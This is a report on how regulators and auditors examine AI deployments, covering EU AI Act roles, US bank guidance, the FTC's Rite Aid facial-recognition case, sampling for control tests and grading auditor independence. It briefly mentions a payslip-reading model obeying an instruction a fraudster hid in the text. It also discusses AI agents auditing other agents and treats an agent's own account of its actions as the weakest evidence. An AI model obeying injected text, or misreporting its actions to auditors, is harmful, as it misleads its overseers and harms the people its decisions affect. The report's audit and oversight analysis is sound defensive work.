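# What regulators and auditors examine in an AI deployment: data, limits on use, suppliers, human oversight, monitoring and records

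## The parts of an AI deployment, who answers for them and which rules apply

In an AI compliance examination, a regulator, an outside auditor or an organisation's own audit staff check whether the organisation's use of artificial intelligence meets the rules that apply to it. Besides examining the model, the trained component that produces the output, they ask where the training data came from and what data the product receives now, which uses the organisation permits, which other companies supply parts of the product, who reviews the output and with what authority, how anyone would notice a fall in accuracy, and whether someone could reconstruct a single decision from the records months later.

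The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is the broadest law on AI and covers most sectors of the economy. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. American regulators mostly rely on older powers over banking and consumer protection, supplemented by guidance on AI.

### Model, system and deployment

A model turns inputs into outputs, such as a score or a text. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition for today's neural networks, in which the model is the architecture plus the trained parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An AI system is the model together with the data feeds, software, interfaces and settings that make it usable for a purpose. Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, draws much the same line: a model is an essential component of a system, but it needs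 further components, such as a user interface, to become one. What an examiner finds at a company is a deployment, which is an AI system in actual use in an organisation, including the people and procedures around it. The Act does not define this term.

The boundary between model and system is less clear in practice. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, along with 37 academic papers selected from 896. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of a model, and many of the 43 describe a model only by its place inside a system. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

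Companies may benefit from drawing the line between the parts of an AI system where it suits them. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, Clearview replied that its algorithm and its database of faces were separate technical components, which would make the algorithm a neutral tool. The firm continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that difference mainly to privacy law, so it is weak evidence of whether Clearview's argument worked.

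American bank supervisors use the word "model" in yet another sense. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. This definition includes formulas that use no machine learning and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules. An auditor should therefore expect a bank's list of models to differ from its list of AI systems.

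### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender receives 3,000 loan applications a day. It rates each one with a scoring model that it trained on its own past loans, and it uses a language model bought from another company to read the applicant's income from a payslip. The system proposes refusing about 1,200 applications a day, or 40 percent, and six employees review those, roughly 200 each. The lender is assumed to lend in the EU when European rules are discussed, and to be a nationally chartered bank when American rules are discussed.

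The lender has two models. The system around them includes the page where applicants upload payslips, the code that sends the income figure to the scoring model, the cut-off score below which the software proposes a refusal, and the screen where a reviewer sees the proposal. The deployment also includes the six reviewers, their instructions, the manager who monitors the figures and any procedure for complaints. Errors can arise where one part passes information to another. If the language model misreads the income on 2 percent of payslips, and each application has one payslip, 60 applications a day will have a wrong figure. Testing the scoring model alone would not reveal these errors, because it would process the applications exactly as designed.

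Who answers for the deployment depends on the roles the AI Act assigns. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the law as it now reads. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. "Putting into service" includes first use by the organisation that built the system, so the lender is both provider and deployer of its loan system. The company behind the language model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can build into their own products. By building it in, the lender also becomes a "downstream provider" under the Act.

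It is normal for one organisation to hold several roles. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a self-assessment questionnaire from artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites recital 83 of the Act and tells an organisation that fits several definitions to go through the questions once for each. If the lender had bought a finished credit-scoring product and run it under the vendor's name, the vendor would be the provider and the lender only the deployer.

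The provider also sets the intended purpose, which is the use it specifies for the system, including the context and conditions of use. Under the Act, an examiner can look for that purpose in the instructions, the technical documentation, and the promotional and sales material. The purpose matters a great deal for the lender. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses, which are subject to the Act's fullest requirements.

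### One model, different deployments

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on how it is used. The language model that reads payslips is part of a high-risk system when it helps decide who gets a loan, but not when it types up the minutes of the lender's staff meetings. The Act's outright bans, in Osborne Clarke's text, include using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that uses an emotion-recognition product to grade the mood of its call-centre staff therefore breaks the law, though it may be able to use the same product, unchanged, lawfully on safety grounds.

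Bank supervisors also consider how a model is used when they judge its risk. The Federal Reserve notes that a similar model may present different risks at two banks, and that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains in a framework for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

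Courts have also had to distinguish an application's developers from the maker of its underlying model. Sun and colleagues report that a Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the model's maker, because it found that components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

Testing still focuses more on the model than on the full system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57 percent of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and 3 percent targeted the full system.

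### The Rite Aid case

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops. According to the complaint (FTC, 2023), Rite Aid and two outside vendors built a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest", mostly people whom the company suspected of theft or other crime. Software compared camera images of everyone who walked in with the pictures in the database. When a comparison scored above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen in consultation with its vendors, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. For most entries, the alert told employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

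Rite Aid's software produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, a single database entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, with hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles. Because of another false match, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Most of the complaint concerns what Rite Aid did or failed to do in deploying the matching algorithm, with very little about the algorithm's design.

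Everything else in Rite Aid's facial recognition system depended on the pictures in its database. The company's written standard called for even lighting, both ears visible, no glasses and a neutral expression, and one vendor had warned that an entry was useless without good photographs. The FTC alleges that staff added stills from security cameras, mobile-phone snapshots and photographs of driving licences, and were trained to "push for as many enrollments as possible". An employee told the vendor that most of the images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because so many of the incidents happened at night. An executive complained that one entry with a bad picture had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day it was uploaded, and that entry carried an instruction to contact the police.

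According to the agency, Rite Aid also never asked whether the product worked. It sought no test results from its first vendor, whose contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy and any responsibility for misidentification. It ran a pilot in a few shops without measuring the rate of false matches. When it later moved to a second vendor, it had every reason to know of the problem but again asked for no evidence of accuracy. The second vendor's alerts contained the words "PROBABLE match" and advice to use discretion.

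Rite Aid let shop staff decide how to respond to alerts but barely prepared them to do so. Its policy called for one to two hours of training, but in nearly all cases the company neither verified nor recorded that employees had received it. The training materials mostly covered how to use the website and app, hardly mentioned false matches, and never taught employees how to compare two faces. The alerts generally left out the confidence score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. Rite Aid told staff to call out the suspect's name before asking the person to leave. This might have caught some mistakes, but by July 2020 most entries in the database had no name. Some employees went further than instructed. When told to observe or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing.

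Employees recorded no outcome for most alerts. The first product could not record outcomes. The second could, and company policy required employees to record one for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two thirds. One picture that a Bronx shop uploaded in May 2020 had generated over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5 percent of the chain's total for the period. More than 99 percent of that picture's alerts came from shops in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of them, and although every recorded outcome was "Bad Match", Rite Aid kept the entry active.

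These are allegations from the party that brought the case. The order imposed a five-year moratorium on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition, according to *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that welcomed the order. The order also required the company to delete the data and any algorithms created with that data. The FTC did not need an AI law because it relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

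A better algorithm would probably have spared some of Rite Aid's customers. The FTC points out that many facial recognition products make more false matches for Black and Asian faces and more errors for women, which is a property of the models. But two thirds of the alerts had no recorded outcome, so nobody can now tell how many of the errors came from the algorithm and how many from blurred pictures. Some of the unfairness came from where Rite Aid chose to put cameras, so improving the model would not have removed it, and accuracy tests would not have revealed it. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

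The lender runs the same risks, though less visibly. Applicants photograph payslips in bad light. The contract for the language model may disclaim accuracy in words much like those of Rite Aid's vendor. A reviewer may see a proposed refusal without seeing how close the score was to the cut-off. If nobody records how often reviewers overturn a proposal, and why, the lender will not know its own error rate.

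### Dangers that come with the model

Looking at the model first can still be justified. A language model that can help an amateur find exploitable flaws in software can do so in a bank, in a school or on a home computer, and good procedures at the bank don't reduce the risk in the other two places. A defect in a widely used model also reaches every product built on it at once. The AI Act partly reflects this reasoning. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, one that can spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on them. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

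In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT because of how OpenAI had collected and processed the personal data used to train the model behind it. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures to it. Sun and colleagues observe that this remedy applied to the service and did not reach the model, where the data may already have become embedded. An examination of the deployment alone would have confirmed the new disclosures but missed the original complaint about the training data.

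A deployer will also find it hard to inspect a vendor's system. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but says the bank should still validate the product by understanding its design and development data as far as it can and by comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

How far the objection holds depends on the model. The lender's scoring model only turns an application into a number, so its dangers come almost entirely from what the lender feeds it and what the lender does with the number. The language model, by contrast, has abilities that the lender never asked for. It might, for instance, follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in the text of a payslip. Even then, the damage depends on the deployment, because a language model that can only return an income figure can do less harm than one with access to customer accounts.

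So an examination needs evidence of both sorts, and different parties are best placed to supply each. The provider of a general-purpose model can test its capabilities once on behalf of everyone downstream. Whoever examines the lender should obtain those results, check that they concern the version in use, and put most of the remaining effort into the payslips, cut-off score, reviewers and records that exist only at the lender. Repeating the provider's capability tests would waste time. Skipping the local tests because the provider's results look good would repeat part of the mistake made by Rite Aid, which neither ran such tests nor asked its vendor about testing.

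A recent amendment to the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers along these lines. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not market a system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has built in reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system to generate such images.

### The rule books and their legal force

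Five documents come up repeatedly in examinations. This report has already mentioned three of them, the AI Act, SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework for examiners. The other two, both from 2023, are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The five documents name many of the same parts of a deployment but differ greatly in how binding they are.

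| Rule book | Parts of a deployment that it names | Legal force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management; data; technical documentation; logs; instructions for deployers; human oversight; accuracy, robustness and security; quality management; monitoring after release | Binding law, with penalties; the high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
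| SR 26-2 | Development and use; validation and monitoring; governance, inventory and documentation; vendor products | Guidance that supervisors cannot enforce; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC framework for examiners | Permitted use; risk classification; human control; governance; model risk; data; privacy; compliance; vendors; resilience; cybersecurity; monitoring; testing; documentation; internal audit; reporting | Resource for examiners; sets no expectations for banks |
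| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies; roles; resources; impact assessment; system life cycle; data; information for interested parties; use; suppliers and customers | Voluntary; outside bodies certify against it, and a contract can demand it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) that take in context of use, testing, monitoring, third parties and response to incidents | Voluntary; NIST issues no certificates |

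SR 26-2 has no separate section on people who review individual outputs. That is a major omission for a lender that relies on six reviewers to catch wrongful refusals. The other documents cover this kind of review more fully.

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the guidance together on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that carries it to national banks, states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not receive supervisory criticism for departing from it. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's text says supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. With the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew the 2011 model-risk guidance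 and a 1997 examination guide on credit scoring models, which was the document closest to the lender's case.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or similar content, or agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies say they excluded both because the technology is new and changing rapidly. They also say a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. In April they said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

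The framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers many of these points. The OCC issued it in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the current administration's name for AI, and a footnote in the framework links the term to both the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. According to another footnote, it applies more to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance covers the rest. The OCC says it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

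The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may use it, and are to match the depth of their review to the importance of the AI use in question. A bank would still be wise to read it, because it gives insight into what examiners may consider, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. That paper also relays the reminder that using AI does not change a bank's existing legal obligations.

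Both American documents apply to a single loan application at the lender. The language model that reads the payslip comes under the examiner framework, and the scoring model that receives the income figure comes under SR 26-2. An examiner who finds that the lender wrongly refused a loan cannot base a violation on either document. The examiner would need to base the finding on a law, such as the federal ban on discrimination in lending, or on a judgement that the bank's practice was unsafe or unsound.

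### What applies in the EU now

Europe has binding rules, but the ones that matter most to the lender do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

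According to the Official Journal, the authoritative record, Parliament took its position on this amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June. The European Parliament's briefing says the EU adopted it on 29 May, which therefore cannot be right. The regulation is dated 8 July, which the EU's legal database labels the date of signature. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

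The main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards supporting the Act were not ready. Companies that follow these European technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act's corresponding requirements once the Official Journal has cited the standards. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and were still developing the rest. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not create the same presumption.

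Other parts of the Act already bind the lender, including the prohibitions and a duty to support staff in learning enough about AI for their work. Regulation 2026/1744 softened this from an earlier duty to ensure that they knew enough. Data protection law also applies throughout. The supplier of the language model has had specific duties since August 2025, when the chapter on general-purpose models began to apply. The lender's duties for its high-risk system are still a year away, although the deployment poses at least as much risk to applicants as the model does.

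The new rules could take even longer to reach systems already in use. Under a grace period that the European Union clarified in the same regulation, a high-risk system that lawfully entered service before the rules apply can continue without extra obligations unless its design changes significantly after that date. The full set of duties then applies, including conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Lenders routinely retrain scoring models and replace language models, and some of those changes may be significant. A lender that hopes to rely on the grace period will need dated records of what it had in service before 2 December 2027 and of every change since.

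## How an examination is carried out

Before requesting any files from the lender, an examiner has to decide where the deployment begins and ends and which requirements to test it against. In *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), commissioned by the European Data Protection Board (the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators), Galdon Clavell has auditors map the whole process, from the moment a case enters the workflow to the way someone uses the decision. The lender's process starts with a photographed payslip and ends with a refusal letter or the complaint that follows. An examiner who looked only at the scoring model would miss the payslip reader, whose errors give 60 applications a day the wrong income.

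Legal requirements usually need rewording before anyone can test them. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sorted the Act's duties for high-risk systems into eleven groups and broke each group into checks. The checks for human oversight include whether an operator can take control at any time and whether logs would reveal tampering. They present this as one workable reading of the law and expect others. An examiner at the lender would then write more specific questions that they can answer from the lender's own evidence, such as whether a refusal letter still goes out after a reviewer reverses the proposed refusal.

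### The inventory and the document request

The examiner then asks for the organisation's list of its AI systems. Galdon Clavell asks inspectors to check that each entry has a name or code, a version and a date, and that a version history records the training parameters behind every change. They also identify who is responsible at each stage of the system's life and look for contracts that divide up the data-protection duties.

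Inventories are often incomplete because a department can sign up for an AI product without telling the people who keep the list. Examiners can check the list against payments to software vendors. For AI agents, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes comparing it with the systems that control user identities, access keys and network connections.

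The Daily Record (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have started asking US banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also ask how banks use vendors, how they protect client data, and whether they have controls such as "kill switches".

State supervisors have gone further and published their material. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' umbrella group, released a resource for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms (CSBS, 2026). It contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), which adds that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American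 banks. Unlike the federal model-risk guidance, the resource also covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026). If the lender held a state charter instead of a national one, its examiner could therefore use one resource for both the scoring model and the payslip reader. *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision.

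Insurance regulators have a common set of questions called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that regulators can use it in several kinds of review, and that it is neither a law nor a certification. Foley & Lardner's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers in the pilot to treat a regulator's request as the early stage of an examination and to inventory their AI.

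A document request works best when the examiner can also learn something from a missing document. Galdon Clavell's list includes the data-protection impact assessment, permissions to reuse data, data-sharing agreements and any approval from a regulator. The inspector marks each item as available, not available or not applicable. An available document needs a link or reference, and an absent one needs a justification. At the lender, "we never assessed the impact on applicants" is a different answer from "our lawyers concluded that we did not have to", which should be supported by a dated memo.

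Banks can also organise the evidence by control (a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a failure). Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes an industry framework of 230 control objectives, developed with more than 100 financial institutions. Many of the objectives specify who owns a control and what evidence it should produce, so an examiner can ask the owner for that evidence.

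### Interviews and a single application

The lender's documents describe how it intends to work, so the examiner also talks to the reviewers, their manager and the engineers, preferably separately, to learn what happens in practice. The examiner asks them to show how they do their work. For example, a reviewer who says that she "always checks the payslip" can open the last case and show where the payslip appears on her screen.

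After the interviews, the examiner follows one application from start to finish, which auditors call a walkthrough. The examiner takes an actual refusal and finds the uploaded photograph, the income figure that the language model returned, the score, the cut-off in force that day, the proposal, the reviewer's entry and the letter. At each step the examiner asks what record remains and who could have changed it. An awkward case, such as one with a blurred photograph and a score just under the cut-off, is a sensible choice because a clean application would not trigger most of the controls.

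Examining one case is enough to find a missing step. If the reviewer's screen shows the income figure but not the payslip, even a careful reviewer cannot catch a misreading. But one good result is almost no evidence of how the other 1,199 proposed refusals that day were handled.

### Design tests and operating tests

Auditors use a design test to check whether a control would work if everyone followed it, and an operating test to check whether it did work over a period.

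Suppose the lender requires a reviewer to confirm each refusal before the letter goes out. For the design test, the examiner reads the rule, checks that reviewers have the information they need to decide, and tries to send a letter without confirmation in a copy of the software. For the operating test, the examiner takes refusals from the past three months and compares the time of each confirmation with the time of its letter. If the design test fails, the operating test can usually wait, because a defective control leaves applicants unprotected even when staff follow it perfectly.

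According to the FTC, Rite Aid's record-keeping failed first in design, because its first product could not record outcomes, and then in operation, because staff neglected to record them in the second product. An auditor who read only the company's policy of recording every outcome would have passed its record-keeping.

Buscemi and colleagues instead distinguish "controls" (governance, documentation and other process checks) from "testing" (measurements of how a system behaves). Either can concern design or operation. A laboratory measurement of the language model's error rate is testing in their sense, but it gives no evidence that the lender's staff caught errors in July.

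The OCC's examiner framework also distinguishes having controls from having evidence that they "continue to operate effectively". It groups the sources of this evidence under "assurance": testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit. It suggests that a bank's controls could be stricter where failure or misuse would do more damage.

### How many cases to check

An examiner cannot read every refusal from a quarter, and so draws a random sample. If a control fails in a share *p* of cases, one random case passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random cases all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

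1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 5 percent and *n* at 59, this comes to slightly over 95 percent. If all 59 cases are clean, a true failure rate of 5 percent or more would have produced that result less than one time in twenty. Auditors express this as 95 percent confidence that under 5 percent of cases fail. With 25 clean cases, they can say with the same confidence only that under about 11 percent fail. A control that fails in exactly 5 percent of cases would pass a 25-case test 28 percent of the time.

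| Random cases, all clean | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of catching a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% or more | 18% |
| 25 | about 11% or more | 40% |
| 59 | 5% or more | 70% |
| 149 | 2% or more | 95% |
| 299 | 1% or more | more than 99% |

The last column matters for the payslip reader, which misreads 2 percent of payslips. An examiner who checks 59 payslips has a 30 percent chance of finding no errors, and would need to check 149 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The number of applications in the quarter hardly affects these figures, provided it is much larger than the sample.

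If one of 59 sampled cases fails, the examiner can conclude only that the failure rate is under about 8 percent. To support a claim of "under 5 percent" with one failure allowed, the examiner has to plan for 93 cases from the start. Adding cases after a bad result until the total looks acceptable makes the test unreliable.

A sample large enough to test the overall error rate may also be too small to test each reviewer or type of case. If 59 cases are spread over six reviewers, each reviewer has about ten, and one who gets a quarter of cases wrong could still have no errors among those ten. To make the 5 percent statement about every reviewer, the examiner needs 59 cases from each, or 354 in all. If errors cluster in photographs taken at night, or in payslips in an unfamiliar language, the examiner should sample those groups separately. The formula does not apply if the lender picks the cases.

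Some controls run too rarely to sample. A monthly accuracy review happens twelve times a year, so the examiner should read all twelve reviews. When a control runs often, a computer can check every case, for example by comparing the time the reviewer confirmed each refusal in the quarter with the time of the letter. This removes sampling error but does not show whether the reviewer looked at anything before confirming.

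### Repeating a test

The examiner can check some results by having the work repeated. People can read a sample of payslips without seeing the language model's figures, and the examiner can then compare their figures with the model's. The examiner can also rerun old applications through the version of the scoring model that was live at the time. If the scores differ from those on file, either the inputs have changed or the lender has kept the wrong version. Galdon Clavell's process also includes tests for bias and, as an optional last step, an adversarial audit.

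An examiner who repeats a test must use a method that does not make the same errors as the system being tested. If the examiner checked the payslip reader with a second copy of the same language model, the copy would probably repeat many of the misreadings, and the check would count them as agreement.

### Findings and repairs

A finding is the auditor's conclusion about whether the evidence meets a stated requirement. A usable adverse finding gives the requirement, what the examiner observed, the cause and the consequence. For example, a finding might say that the lender's procedure requires confirmation before any refusal letter is sent, but that in 4 of 59 randomly selected refusals from July to September, the letter went out before confirmation. It would give the cause as an overnight program that sends every letter left in the queue, and the consequence as four applicants receiving a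 refusal that nobody had reviewed. Four in 59 is 7 percent, but with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percent. The examiner should report that range, or have a computer check every refusal in the quarter.

How the lender must respond depends on how serious the finding is. *FinReg Focus*, a summary of a 2026 federal banking rule by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, distinguishes "matters requiring attention" from "supervisory observations". A bank must correct matters requiring attention and present them to its board, although failing to do so is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice. Observations concern lesser weaknesses. The bank does not have to act on them and examiners do not have to track them, so a small weakness in an AI system could stay open for years without anyone breaking a rule.

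To check a repair, the examiner first repeats the design test, in this case by leaving an unconfirmed letter in the queue overnight. The examiner then draws a new sample only from refusals made after the repair. The 59 cases should be spread over several weeks, even though the lender refuses at least that many people in a day, to include month-ends, holidays and at least one software update.

### Who examines, and with what powers

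The same steps lead to very different consequences depending on who carries them out.

| Examination | Who does it | What they can see | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, internal control (Annex VI) | The provider | Its own files and staff; less of its suppliers' | Nothing on anyone else |
| AI Act, notified body (Annex VII) | An outside body that a member state has designated | Quality system, technical documentation and datasets; model parameters as a last resort | Refusal or withdrawal of a certificate that the provider needs |
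| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A certification body that the organisation pays | Policies, records and staff within the agreed scope | Refusal or withdrawal of a voluntary certificate |
| Bank examination | Federal or state supervisors | The bank's records, without a subpoena | Corrections; orders and fines for violations |
| Data-protection audit by a regulator | A national privacy authority | Personal data, related records and premises | Orders to change or stop the processing; fines |
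| Internal audit | Staff who report to the board | Almost everything in-house; suppliers as far as contracts allow | Recommendations that the board can enforce |
| Government audit office | State auditors | Records of public bodies and programmes | Usually a public report with recommendations |

The lender's conformity assessment under the AI Act will be the first of these. For credit scoring, the Act prescribes internal control, which means the lender itself checks that its quality management system meets the Act, that its technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, and that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to see the file before the system goes into service, but the authority that enforces the Act can demand it afterwards. For a bank, that authority will normally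 be its financial supervisor.

Notified bodies play a larger role in assessing biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. A provider of such a system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards that cover the Act's requirements, or common specifications that do so, which the Commission can issue in their place. If the standards are still not ready when the duties begin, and the Commission has issued no specifications, those providers will have to use a notified body. The notified body assesses the quality system and the documentation, can run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate, and returns for periodic audits.

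Bank supervisors have the easiest access to a firm's data. The *Supervision Policy Blueprint* (2026), from the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, describes supervision as essentially the ability to request and review that data without a subpoena. Supervisors also have considerable informal influence, because banks typically follow guidance such as the OCC's closely even though it does not bind them (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026). Privacy regulators have strong powers over a narrower subject. Galdon Clavell points out that their remit under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is the processing of personal data, not the technology as such, and that they may inspect to collect evidence of an infringement, whereas a company's own audit is meant to show accountability.

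### Quality management and certification

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for developing, testing, changing and monitoring the product. These must cover thirteen areas, including compliance strategy, design control, testing before and after release, data management, risk management, incident reporting, record-keeping and who is accountable for what. A provider may scale them to its size. A financial institution whose internal governance already falls under EU financial law satisfies most of the article by complying with that law, but it must still add risk management, monitoring after release and serious incident reporting.

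An examiner can check whether a lender follows its change procedure by tracing one change. Suppose the supplier replaced the language model in May. Under the procedure, someone should have assessed the change, repeated the relevant tests and approved the new version before the lender used it with applicants. The lender should also have recorded who did each step and when. If the only record is an e-mail from the supplier, the lender did not follow its procedure.

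The European standard on this subject, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. The standards bodies wrote it to fit Article 17, so it concerns the regulated product and the harm the product could do to people's health, safety or rights. Even after the Official Journal cites it, following the standard will not create a presumption that the lender's data are representative or its scores accurate.

ISO/IEC 42001 is broader and less tied to any product, and it includes objectives that the organisation sets for itself. The companion standard ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets rules for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including rules on auditors' competence and impartiality. Certification normally follows a three-year cycle in which auditors first review documents and readiness, then examine practice, and then carry out shorter audits each year. Anyone who receives a certificate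 should read its scope first. A certificate for the lender's customer-service department is not evidence about its loans, and even one that covers lending does not show that any individual score is correct.

### How independent the auditor is

Professional codes class an auditor as either independent or not, based on financial ties and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that AI agents require a finer scale, particularly when the auditor also uses an agent. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions, and the lowest grade becomes the overall grade.

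The first question is who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, and review by a second team in the same reporting line scores 1. An outside firm paid by the audited company scores 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party scores 3. The second question is how many AI components the auditor shares with the system under audit. Using the same model and tools scores 0, and sharing no learned component scores 3. The third question is who could have altered the evidence. An agent's own account of its actions scores 0, and ordinary provider logs score 1. The top two grades require cryptographic protection, the lower against later changes and the higher also against fabrication at the outset.

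The paper's worked example is an agent that checks invoices. The company's internal audit team examines it with a second agent from the same model family, relying on the provider's logs. These three features score 1, 0 and 1, so the audit scores 0 overall. The paper assumes that the second agent is bound to share 90 percent of the first agent's misses, which leaves it about a 10 percent chance of catching a fault the first one missed. It also assumes that an internal team reports what it finds 60 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 5.9 percent chance that the fault is caught and reported. If an operator has rewritten the logs, the chance is zero. Because these inputs are assumptions, the 5.9 percent is not a success rate for real internal audits. The firmer conclusion is that adding more auditors of the same kind cannot remove a blind spot they share. In a study the paper cites,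 nine AI judges from seven model families were measured to carry roughly the weight of two independent votes.

The rule that an audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades is open to dispute, because a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence measure different things. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that redefining the levels on one scale can change the overall grade even when the audit is the same. The three separate grades are probably more useful than the overall grade.

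They would exempt the lender's scoring model from this, since a classifier that rates applications for a human to decide needs only a conventional audit. But the first question still applies to the lender. They suggest a minimum score of 2 on every scale for high-risk uses. The AI Act permits an assessment by the lender's own staff, but that scores 1 at most. The lender could raise the score by hiring an outside firm. It can do well on the second question cheaply, because people who reread payslips share no components with a language model.

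Tamper-proof evidence can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of 3,413 public addresses in which the operator had to exclude 82 because the tool might have read only part of the content. For 74 of those, the tool had stopped exactly at its size limit. A digital signature on such a record would be valid but would authenticate only part of the content. They therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out. They also require a named person, never an AI system, to sign the opinion.

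### Audits of frontier developers

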